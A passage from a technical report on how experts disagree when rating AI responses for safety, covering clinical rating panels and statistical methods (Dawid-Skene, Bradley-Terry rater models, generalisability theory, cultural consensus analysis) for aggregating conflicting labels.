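Jafari and colleagues also point out that C gave a 2 for boundaries to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4. This adds little, because C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses.

The frameworks fit the harm scores less well. B, the safety-first psychiatrist, gave lower harm scores than A, although a safety-first rater might be expected to be the hardest on harm. Perhaps B counted driving a user away as a harm. That explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, as were the interviews, in which the researchers asked the psychiatrists why their ratings had differed. Each framework also belonged to only one person, so C's scores may reflect C's own habits more than the framework. Another psychiatrist with C's cultural orientation might have scored boundaries quite differently.

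### How much weight can three raters bear?

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, meaning that experts in at least one carefully designed study disagreed enough to make averaged labels doubtful. That description is fair, because a study of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can show that such disagreement occurs but not how common it is. The narrow confidence interval around the overall ICC doesn't change this. It presumably reflects the large number of responses, and would be much wider if it also accounted for the choice of psychiatrists.

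No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so the study didn't measure how consistent each one was. Random slips can't explain the 1.69-point gap between A's and C's average ratings on boundaries across 360 responses. But the psychiatrists also disagreed about which responses were better than others, and there the data can't be used to tell careless ratings from considered judgments. If each psychiatrist had rated 50 responses again a month later, the researchers could have estimated how much of the disagreement about which responses were better was stable.

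A larger group provides some weak evidence of disagreement. *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), a news article from Stanford HAI, which partly funded the study, reports that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists when they presented the work at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting. The audience split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The article doesn't include the questions, the number of responses shown or any percentages. The researchers may also have picked examples that they knew to be divisive.

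### OpenAI's clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company changed its model's behaviour toward users in distress. It drew on a much larger group of clinicians, with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. The rating panel may have been smaller, because some of them may only have written ideal responses or given general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses about severe symptoms such as psychosis, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI used their verdicts to report that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o.

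The experts agreed on whether a response was desirable or undesirable 71% to 77% of the time, which the company calls "fair" reliability. This is close to the 77.5% raw agreement among physicians in HealthBench. It is also about twice the rate at which Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists gave identical scores, but those psychiatrists chose among five options rather than two, which makes matches less likely.

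How to interpret 71% to 77% agreement depends on how many of the responses were undesirable, which OpenAI doesn't report. The table shows kappa, assuming the experts call responses undesirable at the same rate.

| Share of verdicts that are "undesirable" | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 25% | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Experts would agree by chance 50% of the time if half the verdicts are "undesirable", but 68% of the time if a fifth are. The same published range could therefore mean moderate agreement beyond chance or almost none.

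If half of all verdicts are "undesirable", a second expert would agree with an "undesirable" verdict 71% to 77% of the time. If only a fifth are, a second expert would agree roughly 28% to 43% of the time, so most of the responses that one expert flagged would pass with another.

The true share of "undesirable" verdicts is hard to guess. OpenAI chose challenging conversations, which should raise it, but the share also depends heavily on the model. On a separate set of difficult mental health conversations, the company's automated grader rated 27% of an earlier GPT-5's responses as compliant with its policy, compared with 92% for the new version. The word "fair" may be a clue, since on Landis and Koch's scale it means a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40. The published range fits that scale's definition only if about a quarter or about three quarters of the verdicts were "undesirable". But OpenAI doesn't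 name a coefficient or a scale, and may have meant the word in its everyday sense.

OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it turned split verdicts into labels. It could have used a majority vote, a senior clinician's ruling or the stricter verdict, or it could have dropped the contested responses. It also doesn't state how many experts rated each response, so outsiders can't tell how many splits there were to resolve. OpenAI says only that measuring disagreement helps it see where professional opinions differ and how to align the model with "sound clinical judgment".

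### When clinicians prefer the less safe answer

Clinicians can also prefer one response but rate another as safer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026) examines this mismatch in data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare answers from medical AI models. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 pairwise comparisons of answers from 13 models. They chose the better answer without knowing which models wrote them, and they also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 counts as a clinically meaningful failure.

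Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their most direct test used the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, about a fifth of the total. The clinician had scored the chosen answer as less harmless than the rejected one in 4.0% of these comparisons, and as no more harmless in 46.0%, including that 4.0%.

These numbers support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The two answers tied on harmlessness in 42% of comparisons, and the clinician chose the safer one in 54%. So when clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they preferred the safer answer about 93% of the time, compared with 97% for accuracy. They may prefer the less safe answer somewhat more often than these figures suggest, because the same person gave both judgments and may have adjusted the scores to fit the choice.

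The ties are a bigger problem for training. A reward model that learns only from preferences has to score one answer higher in every pair, even when the clinician considered both equally safe. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety-related criterion, so the clinician must have chosen it for some other reason or because of a difference too small to register on a five-point scale. A model trained on these pairs would learn to reward whatever led to the choice.

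Length and presentation may well help explain the clinicians' choices, since the preferred answers tended to be longer. Elhassan and colleagues found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted those choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with pseudo-R² values of 0.588 and 0.551, where 0 means no predictive value. But all the features combined reached only 0.731, so the two sets overlap heavily. Completeness is also more than a surface feature in medicine, because leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous.

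Preference and harmlessness look even more separate when the researchers rank whole models. GPT-OSS 120B was the most preferred of the twelve models in their main table, yet it had the highest harmlessness failure rate, at 18.0%. Llama 3.3 70B was second to last in preference, with a failure rate of 6.8%. Across the twelve, preference rank and failure rank are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.06. But the models did not answer the same questions. Some specialties tested only certain models, and models that can read images got harder cases, so a high failure rate may reflect harder questions. The comparisons within pairs are better evidence because the same clinician judged both answers to the same question.

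### Agreement within MOOVE

In the MOOVE data, Elhassan and colleagues report moderate Fleiss' kappa between clinicians for harmlessness and lower values for accuracy. This may be surprising, since accuracy seems the more factual of the two. Part of the reason may be that kappa depends on how common each score is, and failure rates varied widely. Clinicians found an accuracy or harmlessness failure in 0.5% of responses on endocrinology and in 89.9% of responses that interpreted heart tracings. Kappa could therefore differ between two criteria or two specialties even if the raters were equally skilled at both.

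*Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026), another study from the same laboratory, compared each MOOVE clinician's judgments of which answer was better with the consensus of the others. The average kappa was 0.320 across 204 clinicians with ties included, and 0.544 across 156 with ties excluded. Excluding ties makes agreement look stronger because it removes many of the closest calls. Both figures are probably higher than the agreement between two individual clinicians would be, since a consensus smooths out personal quirks. They also measure general preference, so they can't be used as estimates of agreement about safety.

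All of these panels are clinical, so we can't infer from them how closely specialists in biological, cyber or legal safety agree. Agreement might be higher where experts can check part of the answer, for example by running code to see whether it breaks into a test system, but they could still disagree about whether a model should have given that code to a stranger. Published agreement figures may exist for panels in those fields, and a team working in one of them should look for such figures or run a small pilot before using a figure from medicine.

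## How do latent-class models infer a label from conflicting ratings?

When experts disagree, a latent-class model estimates each expert's accuracy and weights their ratings accordingly. A majority vote gives every expert the same weight, although some may be much more accurate than others. The model doesn't need known correct labels because it treats the true class of each response as an unobserved, or latent, variable and infers it from the pattern of ratings across the whole dataset.

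Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the best-known model of this kind in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often clinicians make errors in patient records when nobody knows the true answer. Researchers who collect labels from online crowd workers later adopted the method, and Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018) say in *Fast Dawid-Skene* that nearly every new method still uses it as a baseline.

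### The Dawid-Skene model

For a safe/unsafe label, the model describes each rater by sensitivity, the probability of flagging an unsafe response, and specificity, the probability of passing a safe one. The model also includes π, the share of responses that are unsafe. If there are more than two classes, each rater instead has a table with the probability of each rating given each true class.

The model makes two strong assumptions, that every response has exactly one true class and that raters make their errors independently. Under the second assumption, if expert B misses an unsafe response, expert C is no more likely than usual to miss it.

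For each response i, the model compares two quantities:

uᵢ = π × (probability of each rater's verdict if i is unsafe, multiplied together)

vᵢ = (1 − π) × (probability of each rater's verdict if i is safe, multiplied together)

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the response is unsafe is

qᵢ = uᵢ / (uᵢ + vᵢ)

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of (uᵢ + vᵢ) over all responses, and the best-fitting error rates maximize it.

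A team needs the true classes to count each rater's errors, but it needs the error rates to calculate the classes. Expectation-maximisation (EM) therefore alternates between estimating the two, usually starting from a majority vote, which sets each qᵢ to 0 or 1.

The maximisation step then estimates the error rates as if the current qᵢ were correct. Write xᵢⱼ = 1 if rater j flags response i and 0 if the rater passes it:

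π = Σ qᵢ / N

sensitivity of rater j = Σ qᵢxᵢⱼ / Σ qᵢ

specificity of rater j = Σ (1 − qᵢ)(1 − xᵢⱼ) / Σ (1 − qᵢ)

N is the number of responses, and the sums for rater j cover only the responses that j rated. The expectation step puts these estimates into the formula for qᵢ, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. The likelihood never falls between rounds, but the procedure can stop at a local maximum, so running it from several starting points is sensible.

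### When one expert outweighs two

Suppose 30% of responses are unsafe. Experts A, B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.70, so each misses 30% of the unsafe responses. A has a specificity of 0.98 and wrongly flags only 2% of safe responses, while B and C have a specificity of 0.70 and wrongly flag 30%.

If only A flags a response:

u = 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0189

v = 0.70 × 0.02 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0069

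q = 0.0189 / (0.0189 + 0.0069) ≈ 0.73

If only B and C flag it:

u = 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0441

v = 0.70 × 0.98 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0617

q = 0.0441 / (0.0441 + 0.0617) ≈ 0.42

The model overturns the majority in both cases. The table shows every combination of verdicts.

| Who flags the response | Responses per 1,000 | Probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 344 | 0.02 |
| Only B or only C | 326 | 0.12 |
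| B and C | 106 | 0.42 |
| Only A | 26 | 0.73 |
| A and one other | 94 | 0.94 |
| All three | 104 | 0.99 |

The same calculation can be written as a weighted vote. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (Liu and Wang, 2019) takes the logarithm of the Dawid-Skene formula, which turns the multiplication into addition. For two classes, the score starts at ln(π / (1 − π)), which is −0.847 here. Each flag adds ln(sensitivity / (1 − specificity)), and each pass adds ln((1 − sensitivity) / specificity).

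| Expert | A flag adds | A pass adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.555 | −1.184 |
| B or C | 0.847 | −0.847 |

If only A flags the response, the score is −0.847 + 3.555 − 0.847 − 0.847 = 1.014. If only B and C flag it, the score is −0.847 − 1.184 + 0.847 + 0.847 = −0.337. The logistic function converts these scores back to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.42.

A's flag counts about four times as much as B's, but A's pass counts only 1.4 times as much, because A misses unsafe responses as often as the others do. A single measure of expertise could not capture this difference.

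The gain over a majority vote is modest. If a team gives each response its more probable class, the label always matches A's verdict and is correct for 896 of 1,000 responses, compared with 866 for the majority vote. The model wrongly flags fewer safe responses (14, compared with 69) but passes more unsafe ones (90, compared with 65), which could make its labels worse for safety training. Flagging every response whose probability of being unsafe is above 0.4 would reduce the missed unsafe responses to 46, with 76 false flags. The probabilities are therefore more useful than the hard labels, because a team can choose a cut-off that reflects how harmful each kind of error is.

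### Where the error rates come from

The model can identify A as the better rater without an answer key by comparing how often the experts agree. In this example, A agrees with B on 66% of responses and with C on 66%, but B and C agree with each other on only 58%. If the experts' errors are independent, their verdicts can correlate only because they follow the truth, so the expert whose verdicts correlate most with the others' must follow it most closely. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives exact formulas for the error rates of three medical tests, based on the associations between pairs of tests and among all three.

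EM converges gradually. If the ratings match the frequencies in the table exactly and EM starts from a majority vote, the first expectation step gives a probability of 0.24 when only A flags a response and 0.67 when only B and C do, so the labels still match the majority vote. The values are 0.44 and 0.49 by the fifth step and eventually settle at 0.73 and 0.42. Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure", and a team that stopped after two or three rounds would get different labels than one that ran EM to convergence.

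### Difficult responses and rating scales

The basic model gives a rater the same error rates on every response, however subtle the danger. A model called GLAD adds the difficulty of each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the probability that rater j labels item i correctly:

P(correct) = σ(αⱼβᵢ)

Here αⱼ is the rater's ability, βᵢ is higher for easier items, and σ is the logistic function. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1, but only 55% of the time when β = 0.1. The simple form of GLAD has one ability per rater, so it can't represent a rater like A, who rarely flags safe responses but often misses unsafe ones. It also treats a split between raters as a sign that the response is hard to judge. That fits a reply with an obscure drug interaction better than one on which two equally confident experts disagree.

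Five-point ratings need an ordinal model. The Dawid-Skene model can treat the five scores as unordered classes, but each rater then has 20 separate error rates, and many combinations of true and assigned scores will hardly ever occur in a small dataset. An ordinal model instead assumes that each response has a position on a continuous scale of safety. Each rater perceives that position with some error and has four personal cut-points that divide the scale into five scores. A strict rater has higher cut-points, so the model can correct for strictness without treating it as random error.

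However, such a model gets little information from a rater whose scores barely vary. For example, Jafari and colleagues' expert C gave almost every response a 2 for boundaries. An ordinal model would fit C with a very wide band for that score, so a 2 from C would hardly affect the label, even though C meant it as a judgment on the missing AI disclaimer.

### Models for pairs

When raters compare pairs of responses, researchers can apply the Dawid-Skene model directly by treating each comparison as an item. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model training, with the classes "first response better", "tie" and "second response better". The method drops pairs whose most probable class is a tie, and scores each annotator's reliability as the average probability of a correct label across the three classes.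 In training, it gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree, though under the paper's formula even an evenly split pair keeps half of the maximum possible weight.

A second option extends the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden strength, by adding a parameter for each rater:

P(rater k prefers response 1 to response 2) = σ(αₖ(r₁ − r₂))

The response strengths r₁ and r₂ are the same for all raters. Rater k reliably prefers the stronger response when αₖ is large, chooses at random when αₖ is 0, and consistently prefers the weaker response when αₖ is negative.

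*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses negative values of αₖ. If an expert's choices consistently oppose the shared ranking, the method reverses those choices and trains on the reversed versions. The formula alone can't determine which side to reverse, because changing the sign of every strength and every αₖ leaves all the probabilities the same. The training procedure therefore depends on reliable experts outnumbering opposed ones. In synthetic tests that met this condition, it chose the right direction about 99% of the time.

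Those tests used artificial raters, some of them designed to answer wrongly. Reversing those raters' choices makes sense, but clinicians can also consistently oppose a majority because they have a different idea of good care. The same method would then train the reward model on the opposite of what the clinicians recommended.

### Psychiatrists' preferences in MENTAT

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) used a rater-specific Bradley-Terry model to keep expert disagreement in the labels. Its dataset, MENTAT, contains 203 multiple-choice questions about psychiatric practice. Clinicians wrote 57 of these, on triage and documentation, to have several plausible answers. Eight experts then rated the validity of each of the five answer options from 0 to 100.

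The researchers collected 657 sets of ratings for the 57 questions. They converted each set into comparisons, so an option with a score of 80 beats one with a score of 60, and tied options produce no comparison. This removes differences in how people use the scale. They then fitted

P(expert a prefers option i to option j) = σ(γₐ + αₐ(βᵢ − βⱼ))

where βᵢ is the strength of option i, αₐ is how sharply expert a separates the options, and γₐ is an offset meant to capture habits such as favouring one clear winner. The final label for a question is a probability for each option:

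pᵢ = exp(βᵢ) / Σ exp(βⱼ)

The experts' own parameters don't appear in this last formula. They only help to estimate the strengths.

Lamparth and colleagues assume that most differences between experts are legitimate, so they limit how much the model can discount them. They restrict αₐ to values between 0.5 and 2, so an expert who disagrees with everyone else keeps some influence and the model can't reverse that expert's choices. They also keep questions with very low agreement, since those are the ambiguous cases they want to capture.

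The offset is harder to justify. If two options are equally strong and γₐ = 1, the formula gives a 73% probability that the expert prefers the first to the second, and also a 73% probability that the expert prefers the second to the first. This makes sense only if the order within a pair means something. All eight fitted offsets were positive, as one would expect if the winning option always came first in the data. In that case, the offset would pull the strengths closer together and make the labels softer than the experts' choices imply.

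Lamparth and colleagues calculated a single best estimate of each parameter, and they say that the label probabilities don't reflect uncertainty in those estimates. A label of 0.5 therefore describes a divided preference, but not how much that value might change with eight different experts. Each question received an average of 11.5 sets of ratings from only eight experts, so some experts must have rated the same question more than once, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of ratings.

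After fitting the model, the researchers had one expert identify objectively wrong options, such as an incorrect billing code, and set their probabilities to zero. This step separates factual errors from differences of opinion, which the model can't do itself, but it relies on one person's judgment.

### Why two raters are not enough

A latent-class model can fit the ratings perfectly and still not determine the labels. The two experts in the earlier example of 400 items both passed 263, both failed 47 and split on 90. Here are two explanations that reproduce those counts exactly, treating "fail" as a flag:

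| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items that are unsafe | 45% | 10% |
| Sensitivity of each expert | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Specificity of each expert | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| True class of the 90 split items | All unsafe | All safe |

Two explanations fit the two experts' ratings equally well. In the first, the experts never flag a safe item, so one flag proves that an item is unsafe. In the second, they never miss an unsafe item, so one pass proves that an item is safe. Collecting more ratings from the same two experts would not show which explanation is correct.

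Two raters do not provide enough information to determine the model's parameters. Their verdicts can combine in four ways, and the frequencies of those combinations must add up to 1, so the data supply three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns, namely π and two error rates for each rater. Three raters supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough. Needing a third rater is a serious limitation for datasets like HealthBench, where the median item has only two physicians. Pairing each physician with many different colleagues does not remove the ambiguity if no item has a third rating.

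Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests. If a team gives both tests to two populations with different rates of disease, and each test's error rates are the same in both populations, the data provide six numbers for estimating six unknowns. Their example compared two tuberculosis skin tests in a school district, with an estimated infection rate of 3%, and a sanatorium, with an estimated rate of 72%. The model put the tests' false-negative rates at 3.4% and 3.1%. Among patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the rates were 3.0% and 3.3%. The close match is encouraging, although the confirmed cases came from the same sanatorium study as half of the data.

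A safety team could try the same approach with routine conversations and conversations about crises. But experts would need the same error rates in both, which is doubtful when subtle dangers are more common in one.

Even with enough raters, every solution has a counterpart that fits the data equally well, in which "safe" and "unsafe" are swapped and accurate raters become inaccurate ones. Hui and Walter rule out this counterpart by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. This is usually a mild assumption for a panel of clinicians, but the analyst has to make it because the ratings alone can't establish it.

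Known answers can also supply the missing information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) applied the Dawid-Skene model to labels from only two language models for about 35,000 code comments, and used 500 hand-coded comments to guide the labelling.

### Small datasets and priors

Three raters are enough in principle, but estimates of their error rates can be unstable if few responses are unsafe. If 5% of 360 responses are unsafe, each expert's sensitivity estimate depends on only 18 responses. Even if the team knew which 18 were unsafe, an estimate of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.49 to 0.91.

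Small errors in these estimates can reverse labels. In the example with experts A, B and C, A's lone flag outweighs the other two ratings only if A's specificity is above about 0.945. In a sample of 100 responses, 70 of them safe, three false flags would put A's estimated specificity above that threshold and four would put it below. A also has about a one in four chance of wrongly flagging none of the 70, in which case the estimated specificity could be 1. The model would then treat every response A flagged as certainly unsafe, however the others rated it.

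A Bayesian prior prevents such extremes by adding plausible information before any data are collected. For instance, a team could act as if it had already seen each expert rate ten safe responses and wrongly flag one. If A then made no false flags in 70 real responses, A's estimated specificity would be 79/80, or about 0.99, and a lone flag from A would give a probability of 0.82 instead of 1.

The prior's influence shrinks as the panel rates more responses, if the ratings are enough to determine the answer. With only two raters and no known answers, its influence never disappears, because different explanations fit the ratings equally well and the result depends on the prior. A team should therefore try several reasonable priors and see which labels change.

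### Experts who make the same mistakes

Independent errors are a convenient assumption, but experts who trained together or follow the same guidelines may miss the same things. Suppose that A, B and C all have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, and that 30% of responses are unsafe. A's errors are independent of B's, but C trained at the same clinic as B and always gives the same verdict. The Dawid-Skene model would then estimate:

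| | True sensitivity and specificity | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model treats B and C's perfect agreement as perfect accuracy, so it estimates A to be much less accurate than either of them. Because the model fits the ratings exactly, no test of fit could detect the mistake.

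Real dependence is weaker than this, but it can still matter. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased if the model assumes the wrong structure of dependence between tests. With few tests, standard checks may not be able to tell competing structures apart. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three raters, two of them strongly correlated, in which a model with the right error rates still chooses the wrong label because it counts the correlated votes as separate evidence. Panels of language models are also vulnerable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that its ten judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

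Experts' errors can correlate even without shared training, because some harmful responses are harder to recognise than others. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that the sensitivity of every test may depend on how severe a disease is. Similarly, most experts will recognise a response that encourages suicide, but most may miss one that subtly reinforces a delusion.

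Researchers disagree about how much correlated errors matter. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* argues that assuming independent errors is sometimes reasonable, and found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between different laboratory methods for reading a gene. It adds that researchers can check the assumption if they have more than three tests. But clinicians who read the same textbooks are probably less independent than different laboratory methods, and a panel of three leaves no spare information for checking the assumption.

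Replacing the model with one trusted expert may be worse. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but was still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. If a team uses a senior clinician's verdicts as the answer key, colleagues who are right will appear to be wrong whenever that clinician makes an error.

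The most practical remedy is to obtain reliable answers for some of the items. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up paper that using a definitive test on even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to assumptions about dependence. A safety team could do this for factual questions, such as whether a recommended dose is toxic. It is much harder for questions that have no definitive test, such as whether a chatbot should keep talking to a user who mentions self-harm.

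### How a minority framework becomes an error rate

The assumption of one true class causes a different problem when experts disagree about what "safe" means. Suppose four experts judge responses mainly by whether they could cause direct harm, while a fifth also considers whether the user will keep seeking help. Each expert applies their own framework perfectly. All five rate the same 1,000 responses. The four flag 300, and the fifth flags 200 of those plus another 100 that the four consider safe.

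The Dawid-Skene model gives each of the four experts in the majority a sensitivity and specificity of 1. It gives the fifth a sensitivity of 200/300, or 0.67, and a specificity of 600/700, or 0.86. The fifth expert has made no mistakes, but the model assumes that each response has one correct label, and the majority's labels fit the ratings best. On the 200 disputed responses, the model therefore assigns the majority's label with probability 1, whereas a vote count would have recorded the four-to-one split.

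Huang and colleagues write that the "true preference" in their model is a statistical summary of diverse opinions and is not meant to force a single correct answer. But their method still calculates an annotator's reliability from how often they match that summary, so someone with a consistent minority view gets a lower score and less influence, just as a careless annotator would.

In the basic model, an expert's estimated accuracy depends on who else is on the panel. If three of the other four experts had shared the fifth expert's framework, the model would reverse its labels on all 200 disputed responses and estimate a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.86 for the one remaining expert who focused on direct harm. Models that allow several answer keys can avoid this if the panel is large enough to show that there is more than one.

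## Is the disagreement error, unclear instructions or a difference of principle?

Experts can disagree about a response because one of them made a mistake, because the instructions allow more than one reading, or because they hold different principles. The remedy for mistakes is more ratings or a better statistical model, and the remedy for unclear instructions is to rewrite them and collect new ratings. Neither settles a difference of principle, so someone has to decide which principle the reward model should follow.

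Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, make much the same distinction for safety annotators in general. They warn that the line between an unclear policy and a clash of values is often blurry, because clarifying a vague policy can mean choosing between values. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, name five sources of labeling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. They add that problems which look alike in the labels often need different remedies.

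The ratings alone rarely show why the experts disagree. In the invented example, expert A gave a 1 to the reply that kept a user talking about self-harm without offering a helpline number, and B gave it a 5. A may have given the 1 because they misread the reply, assumed that the scale required a helpline number, or believed that a chatbot should never handle such a conversation alone.

### Asking the same expert twice

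The simplest test is to have experts rate some responses again weeks later, without seeing their earlier ratings. An expert who makes random slips will often contradict the first rating, while one with a settled view will usually repeat it.

For pass/fail labels, a simple model can separate the two. Suppose each expert has a settled verdict on every item but gives the opposite one by mistake with a fixed probability. If an expert repeats their own verdict with probability s, and two experts agree with probability a, then their settled verdicts agree on a share of items equal to

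g = (a + s − 1) / (2s − 1)

For example, if two experts agree on 80% of items and each repeats their own verdict 90% of the time, then g = 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. Their settled verdicts differ on 12.5% of items, and slips account for the rest of the 20% disagreement.

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate answers to patients' questions. At the end of the study, each physician re-rated six answers from the beginning. On a three-point scale, they gave the same rating 97% of the time for correctness and 86% for relevance, but only 47% for whether an answer communicates risks.

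Agreement between physicians on risks was also low, with a coefficient of 0.24. That coefficient is calculated as if every category were equally likely by chance, so on a three-point scale it corresponds to raw agreement of about 49%. Physicians matched their own earlier verdicts about as often, 47% of the time, which suggests unstable judgments more than rival principles. But the 47% comes from only 36 repeated ratings and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 63%. Bologna and colleagues say the sample is too small to support recommendations.

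*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Annotators compared pairs of model responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But ratings by different annotators correlated at only 0.445 for meaning and 0.688 for form. This suggests that the annotators were consistently applying different standards.

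High self-consistency can also be uninformative. Jafari and colleagues' expert C, who gave almost every response a 2 for boundaries, would probably have repeated that score nearly every time. Teams should also choose the repeated items at random, because extreme differences tend to shrink on a second attempt by chance alone. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators re-scored 250 texts, including some on which they had originally differed widely. Their new scores agreed better with each other than with their own first scores. The annotators may have converged on a shared reading of the task, but the way the texts were chosen may also have contributed to this result.

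Repeat ratings can't separate unclear instructions from a difference of principle, because someone who misreads an instruction may misread it the same way every time.

### Splitting up the variance

Generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance in ratings among its sources. It extends the model behind the ICC by splitting the remainder into two parts, rater-by-item and slip:

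rating = overall average + item + rater + rater-by-item + slip

The rater-by-item term is an expert's stable reaction to one particular response, beyond general strictness. Repeat ratings make it possible to separate this reaction from slips:

V(slip) = half the average squared difference between one expert's two ratings of an item

V(rater) + V(rater-by-item) + V(slip) = half the average squared difference between two experts' ratings of an item

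Suppose the average squared difference is 0.4 when the same expert rates a response twice and 2.0 when two experts rate it. Halving these figures gives a variance of 0.2 from slips and a total variance of 1.0. If differences in the experts' strictness account for 0.3, the remaining 0.5 is rater-by-item variance. Half of the disagreement is then stable and specific to particular responses, so it probably comes from different readings of the task or different principles. A large variance from slips would have suggested error. A large variance in strictness would have meant that the experts place the whole scale differently, which a team can often correct.

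If each expert rates each item only once, nobody can separate slips from stable reactions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory to language models acting as judges. It warns that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor", and it ran every judge three times in its experiments.

Generalizability theory can also handle more than two sources of variance. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) divides score variance into seven components, one for each of students, tasks and raters and one for each combination of them. A safety team could do the same with responses, criteria and raters. The rater-by-criterion term would capture differences such as an expert being lenient about harm but strict about disclaimers.

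### One answer key or several?

Cultural consensus analysis comes from anthropology, where researchers often have to work out what a group believes without knowing the answers in advance. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) compares this to working out a test's answer key while grading the people who took it. Latent-class models do something similar, but they assume that a single answer key exists, while cultural consensus analysis can test whether it does.

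The method starts with a table of how closely each pair of experts agrees across many items. If all the experts draw on one shared key and otherwise err independently, the correlation between experts j and k should be

rⱼₖ = cⱼ × cₖ

where c is an expert's competence, meaning how closely that expert follows the key. One set of competence scores then explains the whole table. As *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) describes, researchers estimate the scores by breaking the table into components, and then calculate the consensus answers as an average weighted by competence. Each component has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern it accounts for. A dominant first eigenvalue suggests one key, while a large second eigenvalue suggests that the panel has more than one.

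The table below compares two invented panels of six experts. The diagonal of each agreement table shows the agreement that the model predicts between an expert and someone just like them.

| Panel | Correlation between experts | Average correlation | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | 0.30 for every pair | 0.30 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Two camps of three | 0.60 within a camp, 0.10 across camps | 0.30 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

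These panels have the same average agreement, so a single coefficient could not distinguish them. In the divided panel, the second component gives positive scores to one camp and negative scores to the other, so it also shows which camp each expert belongs to.

In real data, sampling error produces a second eigenvalue even when there is only one key. The test also needs at least four experts. With three, there are only three correlations from which to estimate three competence scores, so nearly any set of ratings will fit one shared key, and the method can't settle whether the three psychiatrists shared one. Four experts give six correlations for four scores, which leaves some information for a test. The method also needs many questions on the same topic, as *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out, so it can't diagnose a split over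 one response.

A mixture model estimates a separate answer key for each group of raters and the probability that each rater belongs to each group. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a consensus model that allows more than one set of correct answers. Suppose two groups are equally common, their keys differ on ten items, and members follow their own group's key 80% of the time. If a rater agrees with the first key on seven of the ten, the odds that they belong to the first group are (0.8/0.2)⁷⁻³ = 256 to 1.

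If dividing the experts into several groups predicts new ratings better than treating them as one group, the panel probably has more than one standard. But a group with only one member could be a person with unusual habits. Two groups could also form because experts read an ambiguous sentence in the instructions differently, and rewriting that sentence would test this.

### What the HealthBench decomposition found

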